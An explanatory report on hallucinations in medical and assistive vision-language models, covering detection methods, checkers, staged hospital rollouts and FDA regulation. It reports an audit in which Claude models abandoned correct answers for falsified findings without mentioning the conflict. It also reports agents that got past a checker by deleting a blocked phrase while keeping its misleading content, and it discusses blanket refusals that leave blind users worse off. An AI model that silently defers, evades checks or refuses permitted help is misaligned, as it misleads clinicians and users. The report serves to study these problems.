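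Developers still have the greater duty, because they have the most control over how often errors occur and how hard descriptions are to check. A warning not to use an app for medicine labels may deter some people, but it doesn't make the app more accurate or help anyone find another way to read the label.

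## Which technical checks reduce unsupported claims, and at what cost?

Software can catch many unsupported claims before anyone reads them, but every method has drawbacks. Checking a model by asking it the same question repeatedly means withholding many correct answers, and having several models vote loses real findings. An error that a model makes every time is also much harder for these methods to detect than a guess that changes from one answer to the next.

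### Asking the same question many times

A model that is guessing often changes its answer when asked again, because the software chooses among the probable words partly at random. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The software asks a question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. H is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. Above a chosen cut-off, the software withholds the answer.

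Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tried this on 706 questions about radiology images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at a setting that makes the wording more random. The same model then grouped the answers it judged to imply each other. The paper calculates the entropy H with base-10 logarithms and doesn't rescale it, so H is at most log 15, or about 1.18. The two cut-offs, 0.6 and 0.3, are about a half and a quarter of that maximum.

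Suppose a model describes a film ten times and says pneumonia seven times, fluid twice and normal once. Then

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.108 + 0.140 + 0.100 = 0.348

| How ten answers split | H | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Answered | Answered |
| 9, 1 | 0.141 | Answered | Answered |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.348 | Answered | Withheld |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.639 | Withheld | Withheld |

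A made-up claim that the model repeats all ten times scores −1 × log 1 = 0 and passes any cut-off. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o wrongly but consistently called a scan a "Noncontrast MRI". Claims that the model makes out of habits learned from training reports can also pass. The hypothetical model described earlier, which adds "unchanged" to 60% of reports on films with a little fluid, would split ten reports six to four and score 0.292, just under the stricter cut-off.

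GPT-4o answered 51.7% of all the questions correctly. With the cut-off at 0.3, it was right 76.3% of the time, but it answered only 334 of the 706 questions (47.3%). The filter removed about 262 of its 341 wrong answers, along with about 110 of its 365 right ones. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%, with 499 questions answered. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't match the paper's own results for the two sets of questions.)

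Much of GPT-4o's gain came from dropping difficult kinds of question. The questions in the largest set were divided equally among the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4o answered only 13.6% of the 125 abnormality questions correctly, and the filter kept just 11 of them. If GPT-4o had kept its original accuracy on each kind of question, the new mix alone would have raised its overall score to about 69%. The last seven points came from separating right answers from wrong ones within each kind of question. A hospital could get most of the benefit by not asking GPT-4o about abnormalities, but the purpose of a radiology report is to describe them.

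Each question cost about $0.72, mostly for up to 210 comparisons between answers, and took about six seconds when the requests ran in parallel. A radiologist who gets no answer can still read the film, but a blind user gets no help unless the app suggests taking a better photograph or offers to call a person.

### Detectors that read internal states

A detector with access to the model's activations can check them for signs of an unsupported claim without querying the model again. Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

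*ReXTrust* scores each statement in reports written by MedVersa. It takes 4,096 activations per word fragment from a layer halfway through MedVersa's network, and a small trained network converts them into a risk score. The small network was trained on statements from 1,923 examinations, which GPT-4o labelled by comparing each one with the radiologist's report. On 424 examinations of other patients, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.875, against 0.80 for RadFlag, which compares findings across several sampled reports. Combining the two gave 0.882, so repeated sampling added little.

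These figures measure how well the detector ranks statements, but the number of errors a hospital would catch depends on the cut-off. The detector was weakest where mistakes can be most urgent. Its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 0.91 for statements about pneumonia but 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. Those scores cover only the statements for which its confidence was highest.

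*HALP* (2026) predicts the risk of unsupported claims before the model writes any text, using activations from one pass over the image and question. Its probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.93 on three of the eight general-purpose models tested. An app could use this score to decline a question or send it to a stronger model. But because the score is computed before the text exists, it applies to the whole answer and can't show a radiologist which sentence to doubt.

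The most informative layer differed between models in *HALP*, and *ReXTrust* covers only MedVersa, so developers would have to build a new detector for each model. They would also need access to the model's internal states, which is available when a hospital runs an open model but not when an app's developer buys answers from OpenAI.

### Letting several models vote

Models from different developers make partly different mistakes, so a finding that only one model reports deserves more doubt. *HalluCXR* tested this by counting how many of its six models reported each of 12 findings on each X-ray.

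| Rule for reporting a finding | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Votes weighted by how well each model's confidence matched its accuracy | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

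The paper's headline reduction of 84.8% is the fall from 32.9% under the first rule, which counts every invention by any of the six models, to 5.0% under the last. No hospital would use the first rule, and the reduction compared with a single model would be smaller.

Based on the number of findings in the test, the last rule removed about 2,500 fabrications and added about 550 omissions, or four to five fabrications removed for each omission added. About 40% of the findings that remained after the vote were still false. Whether the rule helps overall depends on which findings are affected and who checks the draft. Taib and colleagues found that experienced readers coped better with false prompts than with missing ones, so the rule could do these readers more harm than good.

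Voting works poorly when models make the same mistakes. Pairs of models scored from 0.11 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the highest score. Voting with six models also takes six queries, but a subset of three did almost as well overall with half as many.

### Showing blind users where models disagree

When image descriptions disagree and software can't settle which is right, a blind user can often judge. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe an image three times. Another model split the nine descriptions into single facts, then used them to write a longer description that included the alternatives ("marble or glass or wood") and a short summary of what the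 models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only one had mentioned.

Fifteen blind people, some of whom could perceive light, looked for unreliable claims about nine difficult images, including a medicine bottle, a map and a chart. They had up to four minutes for each image.

| Average per image, or total where stated | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
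| Claims reported as unreliable | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly identified (total) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The rise from 0.53 to 2.62 is nearly fivefold, but nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so participants had more to find. The study doesn't report what share they missed, so it's unclear whether the share they caught rose as much.

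The merged summary still gave people a better reason for doubt. Nearly all their objections to it rested on disagreements between models. One man pointed out that if models differed on whether a bottle was square or round, he could find out by holding it. With a single description, people mostly objected to missing detail or tentative wording, and one participant trusted a chart description because it sounded factual, although it contained serious errors.

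Disagreement also made people doubt some true details. One participant doubted a figure for Romania on the map because only some of the models had included it. But an error shared by all three models would appear under "agreements", which would probably make people trust it more.

Eleven of the 15 people liked the summary best, and 13 found the full list of descriptions too much to take in. Even a summary takes time to hear, so it suits a letter or a medicine label better than live video. All the images were chosen to be hard, so the benefit for everyday photographs may be smaller.

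### Steering the model while it writes

Developers can also try to prevent a false word instead of catching it afterwards. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, use a specialist image classifier to guide a report-writing model. The classifier gives a probability for each of 14 findings on the film, and the method uses these probabilities twice:

1. It lists the findings rated above 50% in an extra instruction. The model scores each possible next word with and without that instruction, and the software averages the two sets of scores.
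2. It converts the classifier's probability s for a finding into log(s ÷ (1 − s)), limits the result to between −2.3 and 2.3, and adds half of it to the score of the matching word.

Suppose the model is 60% likely to write "pneumothorax" next, but the classifier puts the probability of a pneumothorax at 5%. The formula gives −2.9, which the limit raises to −2.3. In the second step alone, adding half of −2.3 divides the odds of the word by about 3.2, from 1.5 to 0.47, so its probability falls to 32%. Software that picks the most probable word would then probably write something else. If the classifier wrongly detects a pneumothorax, the same calculation makes the model more likely to report one that isn't there.

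On MIMIC-CXR, the method raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph score from 16.23 to 19.01 out of 100, a relative gain of 17%. The relative gain was 28% on IU-Xray and 4% on CheXpert Plus, another public collection.

This score combines fabrications with omissions, and the paper doesn't count fabrications separately. When Zhang and colleagues removed the second step, which is meant to suppress false findings, the score fell only slightly, to 18.78. Without the first step, which is meant to prevent omissions, it fell to 16.71. The gain may therefore come more from restoring omitted findings than from removing fabricated ones.

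The classifier also gives no information about findings outside its list. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a question-answering model, answers about the location and type of a finding became slightly worse. The method requires no retraining, but it uses the model's score for every possible word, so users usually have to run the model themselves.

Adding image measurements to the prompt has a similar aim. In *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models* (Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues, 2026), texture measurements and a summary of another network's heat map, both taken from the image, reduced the average number of hallucinated keywords per study from 1.14 to 0.60. Adding the radiologist's report reduced it further to 0.25, but a drafting system would not have that report.

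### Reports that mark each finding on the image

MAIRA-2 can write a report that marks each finding with a box on the X-ray. The boxes make the draft easier to check because a radiologist can go straight to the marked spot.

The box shows where the model places the finding, but it does not prove that the finding exists. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* that software can find a plausible region for a statement that the region does not support. A model that falsely reports a pneumothorax has learned from its training where one would be. A box could make the false finding more convincing, as the false aneurysm marks did for residents in the study by Kim and colleagues.

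A finding that the report omits has no box on the image, and a negative finding such as "no pneumothorax" has no single location to mark. Boxes don't help blind users check a claim, because checking requires seeing what is inside the box.

### Taking the image away

A better way to test whether a statement depends on the image is to remove the evidence and check whether the model still makes the statement. CLEAR, a detector built by Zou and colleagues, splits a report into short statements and uses MAIRA-2 to find the image region for each one. It then blurs that region and has the original model write a new report. If "fluid around the left lung" still appears after the lower left lung is blurred, the model may have produced it from learned patterns rather than from the image. CLEAR combines this check with a measure of how well the statement matches the image before and after blurring.

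For MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR reached an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.734 for semantic entropy and 0.766 for a version adapted to images. With three other models, CLEAR scored between 0.684 and 0.791. Zou and colleagues also made 100 pairs of statements that differed in one detail, such as the side of the body or the word "no". On the pairs from reports, CLEAR scored 0.801 and RadFlag scored 0.767.

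These scores are moderate, partly because some true statements also still appear when the image is blurred. If part of a healthy lung is blurred, the model is still likely to write "No pneumothorax" or a remark about the whole chest. The method also takes a lot of computation, since checking each statement requires generating at least one new report.

Removing the whole image is simpler and takes one extra query. In the painkiller example, the model outputs 200 mg both without a photograph and with a blurred one of a 400 mg packet, so the test flags the answer as a guess. With a sharp photograph of the same packet, the model outputs 400 mg and the answer passes. But the answers also match when a sharp photograph shows a real 200 mg packet, so the test would wrongly flag correct answers for the most common strength.

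The comparison is therefore most useful when a model can't easily guess the answer. Models can seldom answer questions about a scanned document without seeing it, so getting the same answer about a letter with and without the image would be a strong warning that the answer is ungrounded. The image made almost no difference on the expert medical questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, so a match there would be only weak evidence of a problem.

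### Rules and second models as checkers

Another system can check a statement before it enters a patient's record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of checker in a simulation with invented patients. Six AI agents (models that use software tools to read and change records) summarised who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. In nearly half of the 1,638 attempts, one document contained a misleading statement, such as a claim in an outside letter that a pneumothorax was on the wrong side.

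The first checker applied 11 fixed rules, which tested, for instance, whether a cited report existed and was current, and whether the records confirmed a claimed conversation. The second was a language model that checked each proposed entry against the documents for contradictions, overstated certainty and missing facts. A high-severity error was one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

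| Safeguard | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocked actions that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| Permissions, rules and model checker | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

The fall with rules alone could be due to chance. Adding the model checker lowered the rate by another 3.5 percentage points, which was unlikely to be chance. Together, the two prevented about 62 faulty attempts per 1,000 but caused about 740 unnecessary blocks. The agents could revise a blocked entry, and their success at the tasks did not measurably fall, but a radiologist might lose patience with clearing 12 false alarms for each error avoided.

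A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the blocked phrase but kept the misleading content. A larger checker model, tried with two of the agents, did not reduce errors further.

The simulation used only text, so it did not test whether a checker can spot a false finding on an X-ray. It applies better to made-up claims about things outside the image. For example, MedVersa falsely claimed that someone had been told about a pneumothorax, and a rule could check that kind of claim against the records.

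Checkers that proofread reports have similar limits. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 200 reports in which GPT-4 found 82% of clinically significant errors and correctly cleared 92% of the rest. If a checker did as well on 1,000 of MAIRA-X's drafts, of which 46 would contain a critical error, it would flag 38 of those and 76 drafts without one, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false. A checker given only the text would probably do worse, because an invented finding can be consistent with the rest of the report.

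### Models that give in to false findings

Passing a checker's verdict back to a model creates another risk, because the model may accept a wrong verdict. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, an audit from August 2026, measured how often four Claude models accepted false findings. The models answered yes/no questions about 20 radiology images, then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool they could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often they gave up a correct answer.

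| Model | False finding from a tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Each percentage is based on only 13 to 18 cases. Sonnet 5 looks more resistant to the tool than it was, because it often didn't call the tool. When it did, it accepted the tool's finding 37.5% of the time. The models also received the tool's finding as data they had requested but the radiologist's as an ordinary message, so the audit can't show that models accept findings more readily because they come from a radiologist rather than a tool.

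Opus 5 may have resisted the tool's errors only because it ignored the tool. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. A model that ignores its tools would also ignore a checker that had found a real mistake.

The models almost never mentioned the conflict in their explanations. Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of a patient's diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After the false message, it reported that the dome shape was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone reading only the second answer would take it for a careful reading of the film. Telling the models to check the tool's findings against the image lowered the rate for three of the four, but with so few cases the improvement could be due to chance.

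Showing a checker's objection to the radiologist is therefore safer than letting the drafting model resolve it alone. An app for blind people has no equivalent reviewer, so it should tell the user when a detail is disputed.

### Cheap checks on the input and output

The simplest safeguard is to confirm that there is an image before asking a model to describe it. Software should check that the file opens, is not blank and, in a hospital, belongs to the right patient and examination. Asadi and colleagues showed that a line of text announcing an attachment is not enough. Checking the file would stop most mirages at almost no cost, but it would not prevent false claims about a real image.

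The text sent with an image also needs checking. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, a single frontal film and the "comparison" section of the original report, which often refers to earlier scans. The model's RadGraph score fell from 7.59 to 5.88. A drafting system can avoid this by removing references to images it isn't sending to the model.

An app can measure a photograph's blur and darkness before it answers, but refusing every poor photograph would also block many correct answers. In the test by Garg and colleagues, rejecting all the faulty photographs would have prevented about 284 wrong captions by GPT-4.1 but lost about 846 correct ones. Asking for another photograph, with advice on how to move the phone, inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

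The length of an answer is also easy to measure and can help identify errors. In *HalluCXR*, flagging every output longer than 745 characters would have caught 68.7% of outputs with errors and left 89.3% of error-free outputs unflagged. Much of this result came from the type of question, because requests for a diagnosis produced both long answers and many errors. Among plain descriptions of an X-ray, length predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.645.

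Asking a model to rate its own confidence can be misleading. Qwen2-VL output a confidence of 100% for 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained an error.

### The methods compared

Yi and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which cross-checking between models cut hallucinations from 8–15% of outputs to almost none when the models could also look up reference material. Those tests used synthetic or selected cases, and Yi and colleagues found almost no evidence from prospective trials in hospitals. None of the studies in the table involved live use either, so the last column gives each study's test setting.

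| Method | Access needed | Gain | Cost or weakness | Tested in live use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (Wienholt and colleagues) | Answers only | GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3% | 53% of questions unanswered; about $0.72 per question | No, archived images |
| *ReXTrust* | Internal states and labelled reports | AUROC 0.875 | Retraining for each model; weak on pneumothorax and tubes | No, archived X-rays |
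| *HALP* | Internal states | AUROC up to 0.93 | A new probe for each model; no score for single statements | No, general image tasks |
| Six-model vote (*HalluCXR*) | Answers from six models | Up to 84.8% fewer fabrications | Missed findings rose from 12.4% to 51.9%; six queries | No, archived X-rays |
| Showing disagreements (*Surfacing Variations*) | Answers from three models | Unreliable claims reported per image rose from 0.53 to 2.62 | Nine queries, more listening, more false alarms | No, 15 blind people in a controlled study |
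| Guidance by a classifier (Zhang and colleagues) | Word scores and a classifier | RadGraph score rose from 16.23 to 19.01 | Covers 14 findings; copies the classifier's errors | No, archived X-rays |
| Boxes around findings (MAIRA-2) | A model trained to draw them | Quicker to check; effect on errors not measured | No proof that a finding is real; no use to blind users | No, archived X-rays |
| Blurring the evidence (Zou and colleagues) | Answers and a model that locates findings | AUROC up to 0.798 on MIMIC-CXR | At least one new report per statement | No, archived images |
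| Rules and a model checker (Eminovic and colleagues) | Proposed entries and patient records | High-severity errors fell from 19.4% to 13.2% of attempts | Two-thirds of blocks unnecessary; cannot check images | No, simulation with invented patients |
| Checking that an image arrived | The image file | Should stop most mirages; not measured | Almost none | No direct test |

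## What safeguards do hospitals, app makers and regulators apply?

Hospitals that use AI to draft radiology reports rely mainly on the radiologist who signs each report. They also introduce the software gradually and keep records of what it wrote. Makers of apps that describe images to blind people warn users not to rely on AI for dangerous tasks, and some offer a sighted helper or a second description. In the United States, companies cannot sell software that drafts reports from medical images until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. Description apps probably reach blind Americans without any official check of their accuracy.

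### How Northwestern introduced its drafts

Northwestern Medicine first gave draft reports from an AI model to a limited group of radiologists, then extended them in stages to more locations and imaging sections. A staged rollout limits how many patients a faulty model can affect. It also leaves some radiologists without the model, and comparing the two groups let Huang and colleagues check that reporting had not simply become faster everywhere.

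The system logged every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. An investigator can use such a record to tell whether a false sentence in a signed report came from the model or the radiologist.

The log is less useful for finding errors, because it records what the radiologist changed or kept but not whether the model was right. To find errors the radiologist missed, someone has to reread the images or compare the reports with a more accurate test, such as a CT scan.

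These audits need to be large. If one signed report in 200 contained a false finding from a draft (a hypothetical rate), an audit of 100 reports would have only a 39% chance of including at least one such report (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The hospital would have to reread about 600 reports for a 95% chance. Northwestern's peer review covered 400 reports that began as drafts, which would give it a chance of about 87%.

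Northwestern also tested its pneumothorax alerts in shadow mode, meaning the software analysed new patients' X-rays but did not show the alerts to their doctors. Over 11 weeks, it flagged 24 of the 33 cases it was designed to catch. It also flagged six X-rays that did not meet the criteria for an alert, because details of the patient's location and earlier scans had reached the electronic record late. A test on archived images with complete records would probably have missed that fault.

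Withholding the alerts delayed care for at least two patients. The software identified a large pneumothorax in one patient, but a preliminary reading missed it and the emergency department sent the patient home. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. In another patient, the care team noticed a pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

Huang and colleagues do not describe any label that shows later readers which sentences the model wrote. Labels would be hard to apply after editing, when a sentence may be partly the model's and partly the radiologist's. They also may not make readers more careful. In an earlier experiment, wrong advice misled doctors whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. A label could still help someone trace an error.

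All these measures supplement the radiologist's own check. Alshahrani and Behzad cite studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays in which AI's false-positive rate was 5.8 to 27.6% before radiologists reviewed its output and 2.4 to 12.6% afterwards. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, radiologists removed slightly more than half of the false positives. They might remove a smaller share of false sentences, because many sentences are harder to check than a mark on an image.

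### Breakthrough designations and clearance

US law treats software that analyses medical images for diagnosis as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law to reporting tools. If software turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary for the radiologist to review and finalise, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it as a device.

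This boundary makes sense because radiologists can quickly check a summary against findings they have just dictated, but they have to go back to the image to check findings that a model produced.

By late June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any of the new drafting tools (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). But radiology practices were already using them in research studies that ethics boards had approved. The hospital group Hartford HealthCare was about to try Aidoc's First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

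Three drafting products received a Breakthrough Device Designation in 2026. The designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, flexibility in designing trials where appropriate, and priority review of its application. The company still has to show that the product is safe and effective before selling it. A 510(k) clearance, by contrast, allows a company to sell a device that the FDA has found substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

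| Product | What it does | FDA decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR, owned by Radiology Partners | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, March |
| Aidoc's First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, June |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November |
| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Marks four categories of finding on the image | 510(k) clearance, September |

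First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly, but its designation covers only four life-threatening findings, according to a footnote in Imaging Technology News (2026).

The company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026) describes the software as investigational and not cleared. It also says that only 16% of devices with this designation have received marketing authorisation. Designation therefore does not guarantee clearance, although the share may rise because some of the other devices are probably still in development.

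Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In a separate internal test, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The second figure is promising, but the announcement does not show how many false findings the drafts contained or how many of those errors radiologists would have removed.

DeepHealth's FDA-cleared chest X-ray software detects and locates nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities in the centre of the chest, around the roots of the lungs and in the space around the lungs, including pneumothorax. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as built on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks. European customers already use a version with the CE mark required to sell medical devices in the European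 Union. The FDA has therefore accepted this kind of model for the narrow task of marking a few types of abnormality, while the radiologist writes the report.

It is much harder to show that a drafting tool is reliable, because it can report so many more findings. If the software's specificity (the share of people without a finding whom it correctly clears) is the same for every finding and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding in a healthy patient is

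1 − specificityⁿ

where n is the number of findings the software looks for. The specificities in this table are illustrative.

| Findings the software looks for | Chance of a false finding at 99% specificity | At 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% |

One odd shadow can produce several false findings, so real errors are not independent, but the problem remains. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every possible finding would be "infeasible". A draft can also get locations, severity and changes over time wrong. Studies that grade whole reports, like the one at the Mayo Clinic, avoid testing each finding separately but include few examples of rare diseases.

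### Sign-off as a substitute for official review

Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. It argued that radiologists could readily detect changes affecting safety and effectiveness by looking at the images or through routine testing. If radiologists reliably caught software errors, there would be less need for the FDA to review the software first. The petition covered software that detects, diagnoses or prioritises findings, not software that drafts reports.

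The FDA rejected the petition in April 2026, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency replied that an error by the software may not be discovered until a wrong diagnosis has harmed the patient. For example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether an alarm on a screening mammogram is true or false.

This is a strong objection to relying on sign-off alone. Radiologists can look at the image again, but it does not always contain the answer. A draft that calls an ambiguous lump cancer is harder for them to correct than one that calls a normal film abnormal.

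The FDA also had evidence that its reviews find problems. Over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared under one product code, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had clearance for a similar product.

FDA clearance is limited evidence that a device benefits patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* covers a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI-based devices, only three of which had been tested to see whether they improved patients' health.

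A model may also perform differently in a new hospital, with other scanners and patients. In its comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology (ACR) called for each site to have a quality programme that covers AI before, during and after its introduction, and proposed accrediting practices on this basis. Such a programme would need evidence like Northwestern's logs and peer review.

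### Software that hospitals build or adapt

Northwestern developed its own model, so the rules for commercial products do not settle which FDA requirements apply to it. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) quotes an FDA regulation that exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make devices "solely for use in their practice". In the FDA's example, a doctor who creates an app for recording patients' heart rhythms and lets colleagues in the same group practice use it is not a manufacturer, but would become one by promoting the app to doctors in general.

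Thompson and Snyder think hospitals that hire engineers to write software, with advice from doctors, may fall outside this exemption. They reason that state medical boards supervise doctors but are not equipped to supervise software development, and that the FDA tends to step in where no other regulator does, as it did with hospitals that cleaned single-use devices for reuse. This is a legal argument, not a ruling. JD Supra's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* also warns hospitals that building or deploying AI tools can bring obligations under medical device rules.

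An ethics board approved Northwestern's study and waived patient consent because it judged that collecting the data posed minimal risk. Such boards decide whether research is acceptable, but they do not certify that a model is accurate enough for routine care.

The rules are even less clear when a company supplies a general model and a hospital finishes training it on local images. In August 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a division of the large practice Radiology Partners, asked the FDA to clarify who is responsible. Mosaic's position is that a model designed and marketed for diagnostic imaging is a device even if the customer trains it further, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*.

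RT Medical explains that if the FDA agrees, many models that hospitals now receive may lack a required authorisation. If the FDA disagrees, a developer could avoid review by leaving the last training step to the customer. Some developers' contracts also disclaim responsibility for reliability, which leaves radiologists to decide whether a model is suitable.

Mosaic's question is reasonable, but the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced in March that Mosaic's Cognita unit is seeking FDA clearance, and Cognita would benefit if competitors had to do the same.

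### Warnings and second descriptions for blind users

Makers of description apps have no radiologist to rely on, so they leave more of the checking to the user. Be My Eyes' 2023 warning to users of Be My AI covered prescriptions, allergens and crossing a street. The company also said that AI should never replace a white cane or a trained guide dog. OpenAI did not consider the version of GPT-4V behind the app fit for any medical function.

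These warnings are justified, and they can prevent harm when the user has another way to get the information, such as phoning a pharmacist to confirm a dose. But many blind people still rely mainly on AI to read medicine labels, and for them the warnings may mainly assign responsibility for errors they cannot detect.

Freedom Scientific gives more practical help with checking. Its Picture Smart feature describes images for users of JAWS, a screen reader (software that reads a computer screen aloud). *Picture Smart Challenges* (Jones, 2024) explains that the feature provided descriptions from two AI services so that users could compare them.

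Jones also suggests comparing a description with what the user already knows. One description of a concert photograph included the crowd singing along, a detail Jones rejected because the band was playing an instrumental. For critical matters such as medical information, Jones advises users never to rely on Picture Smart alone. If a description must be exactly right, a sighted person should check it against the image.

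The experiment by Chen, Iyer and Pavel supports using several descriptions, but comparing them cannot reveal an error that all the services make. A second description is therefore a better safeguard for scenes and objects than for small print on a medicine packet, where two services may misread a blurred digit in the same way.

### Handing over to a person

Be My Eyes lets users leave the AI session and connect directly to a sighted volunteer, who can see the object on a live call. The volunteer can ask the user to turn it or move it into better light, which often helps more than a second opinion on the same poor photograph.

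The call takes time and reduces the user's privacy, and Jones points out that people can also describe an image inaccurately. The call is usually still worth making to check a dose or an allergen.

Users would get more from these calls if the app could tell them when to call. As a hypothetical example, suppose an app misreads 5% of medicine labels, and users ask a person to check a random 20% of readings. If the person is always right, 4% of readings remain wrong. If users instead checked the 20% of readings that the app rated least reliable, and these contained 60% of the errors, only 2% would remain wrong for the same number of calls. The benefit depends on how well the app can identify readings that are likely to be wrong, and a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to that.

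### When a refusal does harm

Developers can also make a model refuse certain requests. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people in photographs and reported that it refused more than 98% of the time. This protects those people's privacy but does little to protect blind users from false descriptions. Most of the refusals in the diary study were also about privacy.

Be My AI's testers argued strongly against limits on describing faces. They wanted the app to tell them what the people they met looked like and to describe photographs of their relatives and themselves. Sighted people can get this information by looking around or in a mirror. OpenAI's system card outlines a planned compromise in which the app would describe faces without naming anyone.

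The safety case for refusing to read medicine labels is stronger, but refusing prevents harm only if what the user does instead is safer. Suppose an app misreads 2% of doses. If it refuses and the user calls a pharmacist, the risk of a wrong dose falls. If the user relies on memory and is wrong 5% of the time, the risk more than doubles. People who live alone or do not want to reveal a medical condition may be the least likely to ask for help.

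A blanket refusal also treats a sharp photograph of large print like a blurred one of small print. A better app would read what is legible and offer to call a person about the rest. For a prescription, it could recommend a pharmacist or a talking label even when the print looks clear.

### Does medical-device law cover description apps?

US law already has a category that could include some description tools. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an *electronic vision aid* as an electronic sensor that a person with impaired vision uses to turn images of objects into sounds or touch signals. The regulation dates from 1987, but camera glasses that describe what is in front of the wearer fit its wording well.

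Even so, the FDA would not test a product's descriptions before sale just because the product fell into this category. FDA's *Product Classification* places electronic vision aids in class I, the least regulated class, and exempts them from 510(k) review. Makers must still follow good manufacturing practice rules. The exemption has limits, so it may not cover every product that uses a vision-language model.

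The FDA has stricter rules for a device that sends patterns from a camera to electrodes in the user's mouth. It is a class II prescription device, subject to additional requirements called special controls, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 886.5905*. The FDA intends it to be used with other aids, such as a white cane or guide dog, and Be My Eyes similarly tells its users to keep using theirs.

A phone app might not count as a medical device. The FDA's *Examples of Mobile Apps That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes general-purpose tools, such as an app that turns the phone into a magnifying glass, if the maker does not specifically intend them for medical purposes. The maker of an app that describes shirts, parcels and street scenes could argue that it is also a general-purpose tool.

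It is less clear whether an app that reads a medicine label counts as a medical device. The FDA treats software as a device if it gives patients or caregivers recommendations about treatment, and it counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. An app that analysed a photo of a rash and suggested a diagnosis would therefore probably be a device. The ACR likewise notes that online AI services that interpret medical images for consumers generally fall under the FDA's authority.

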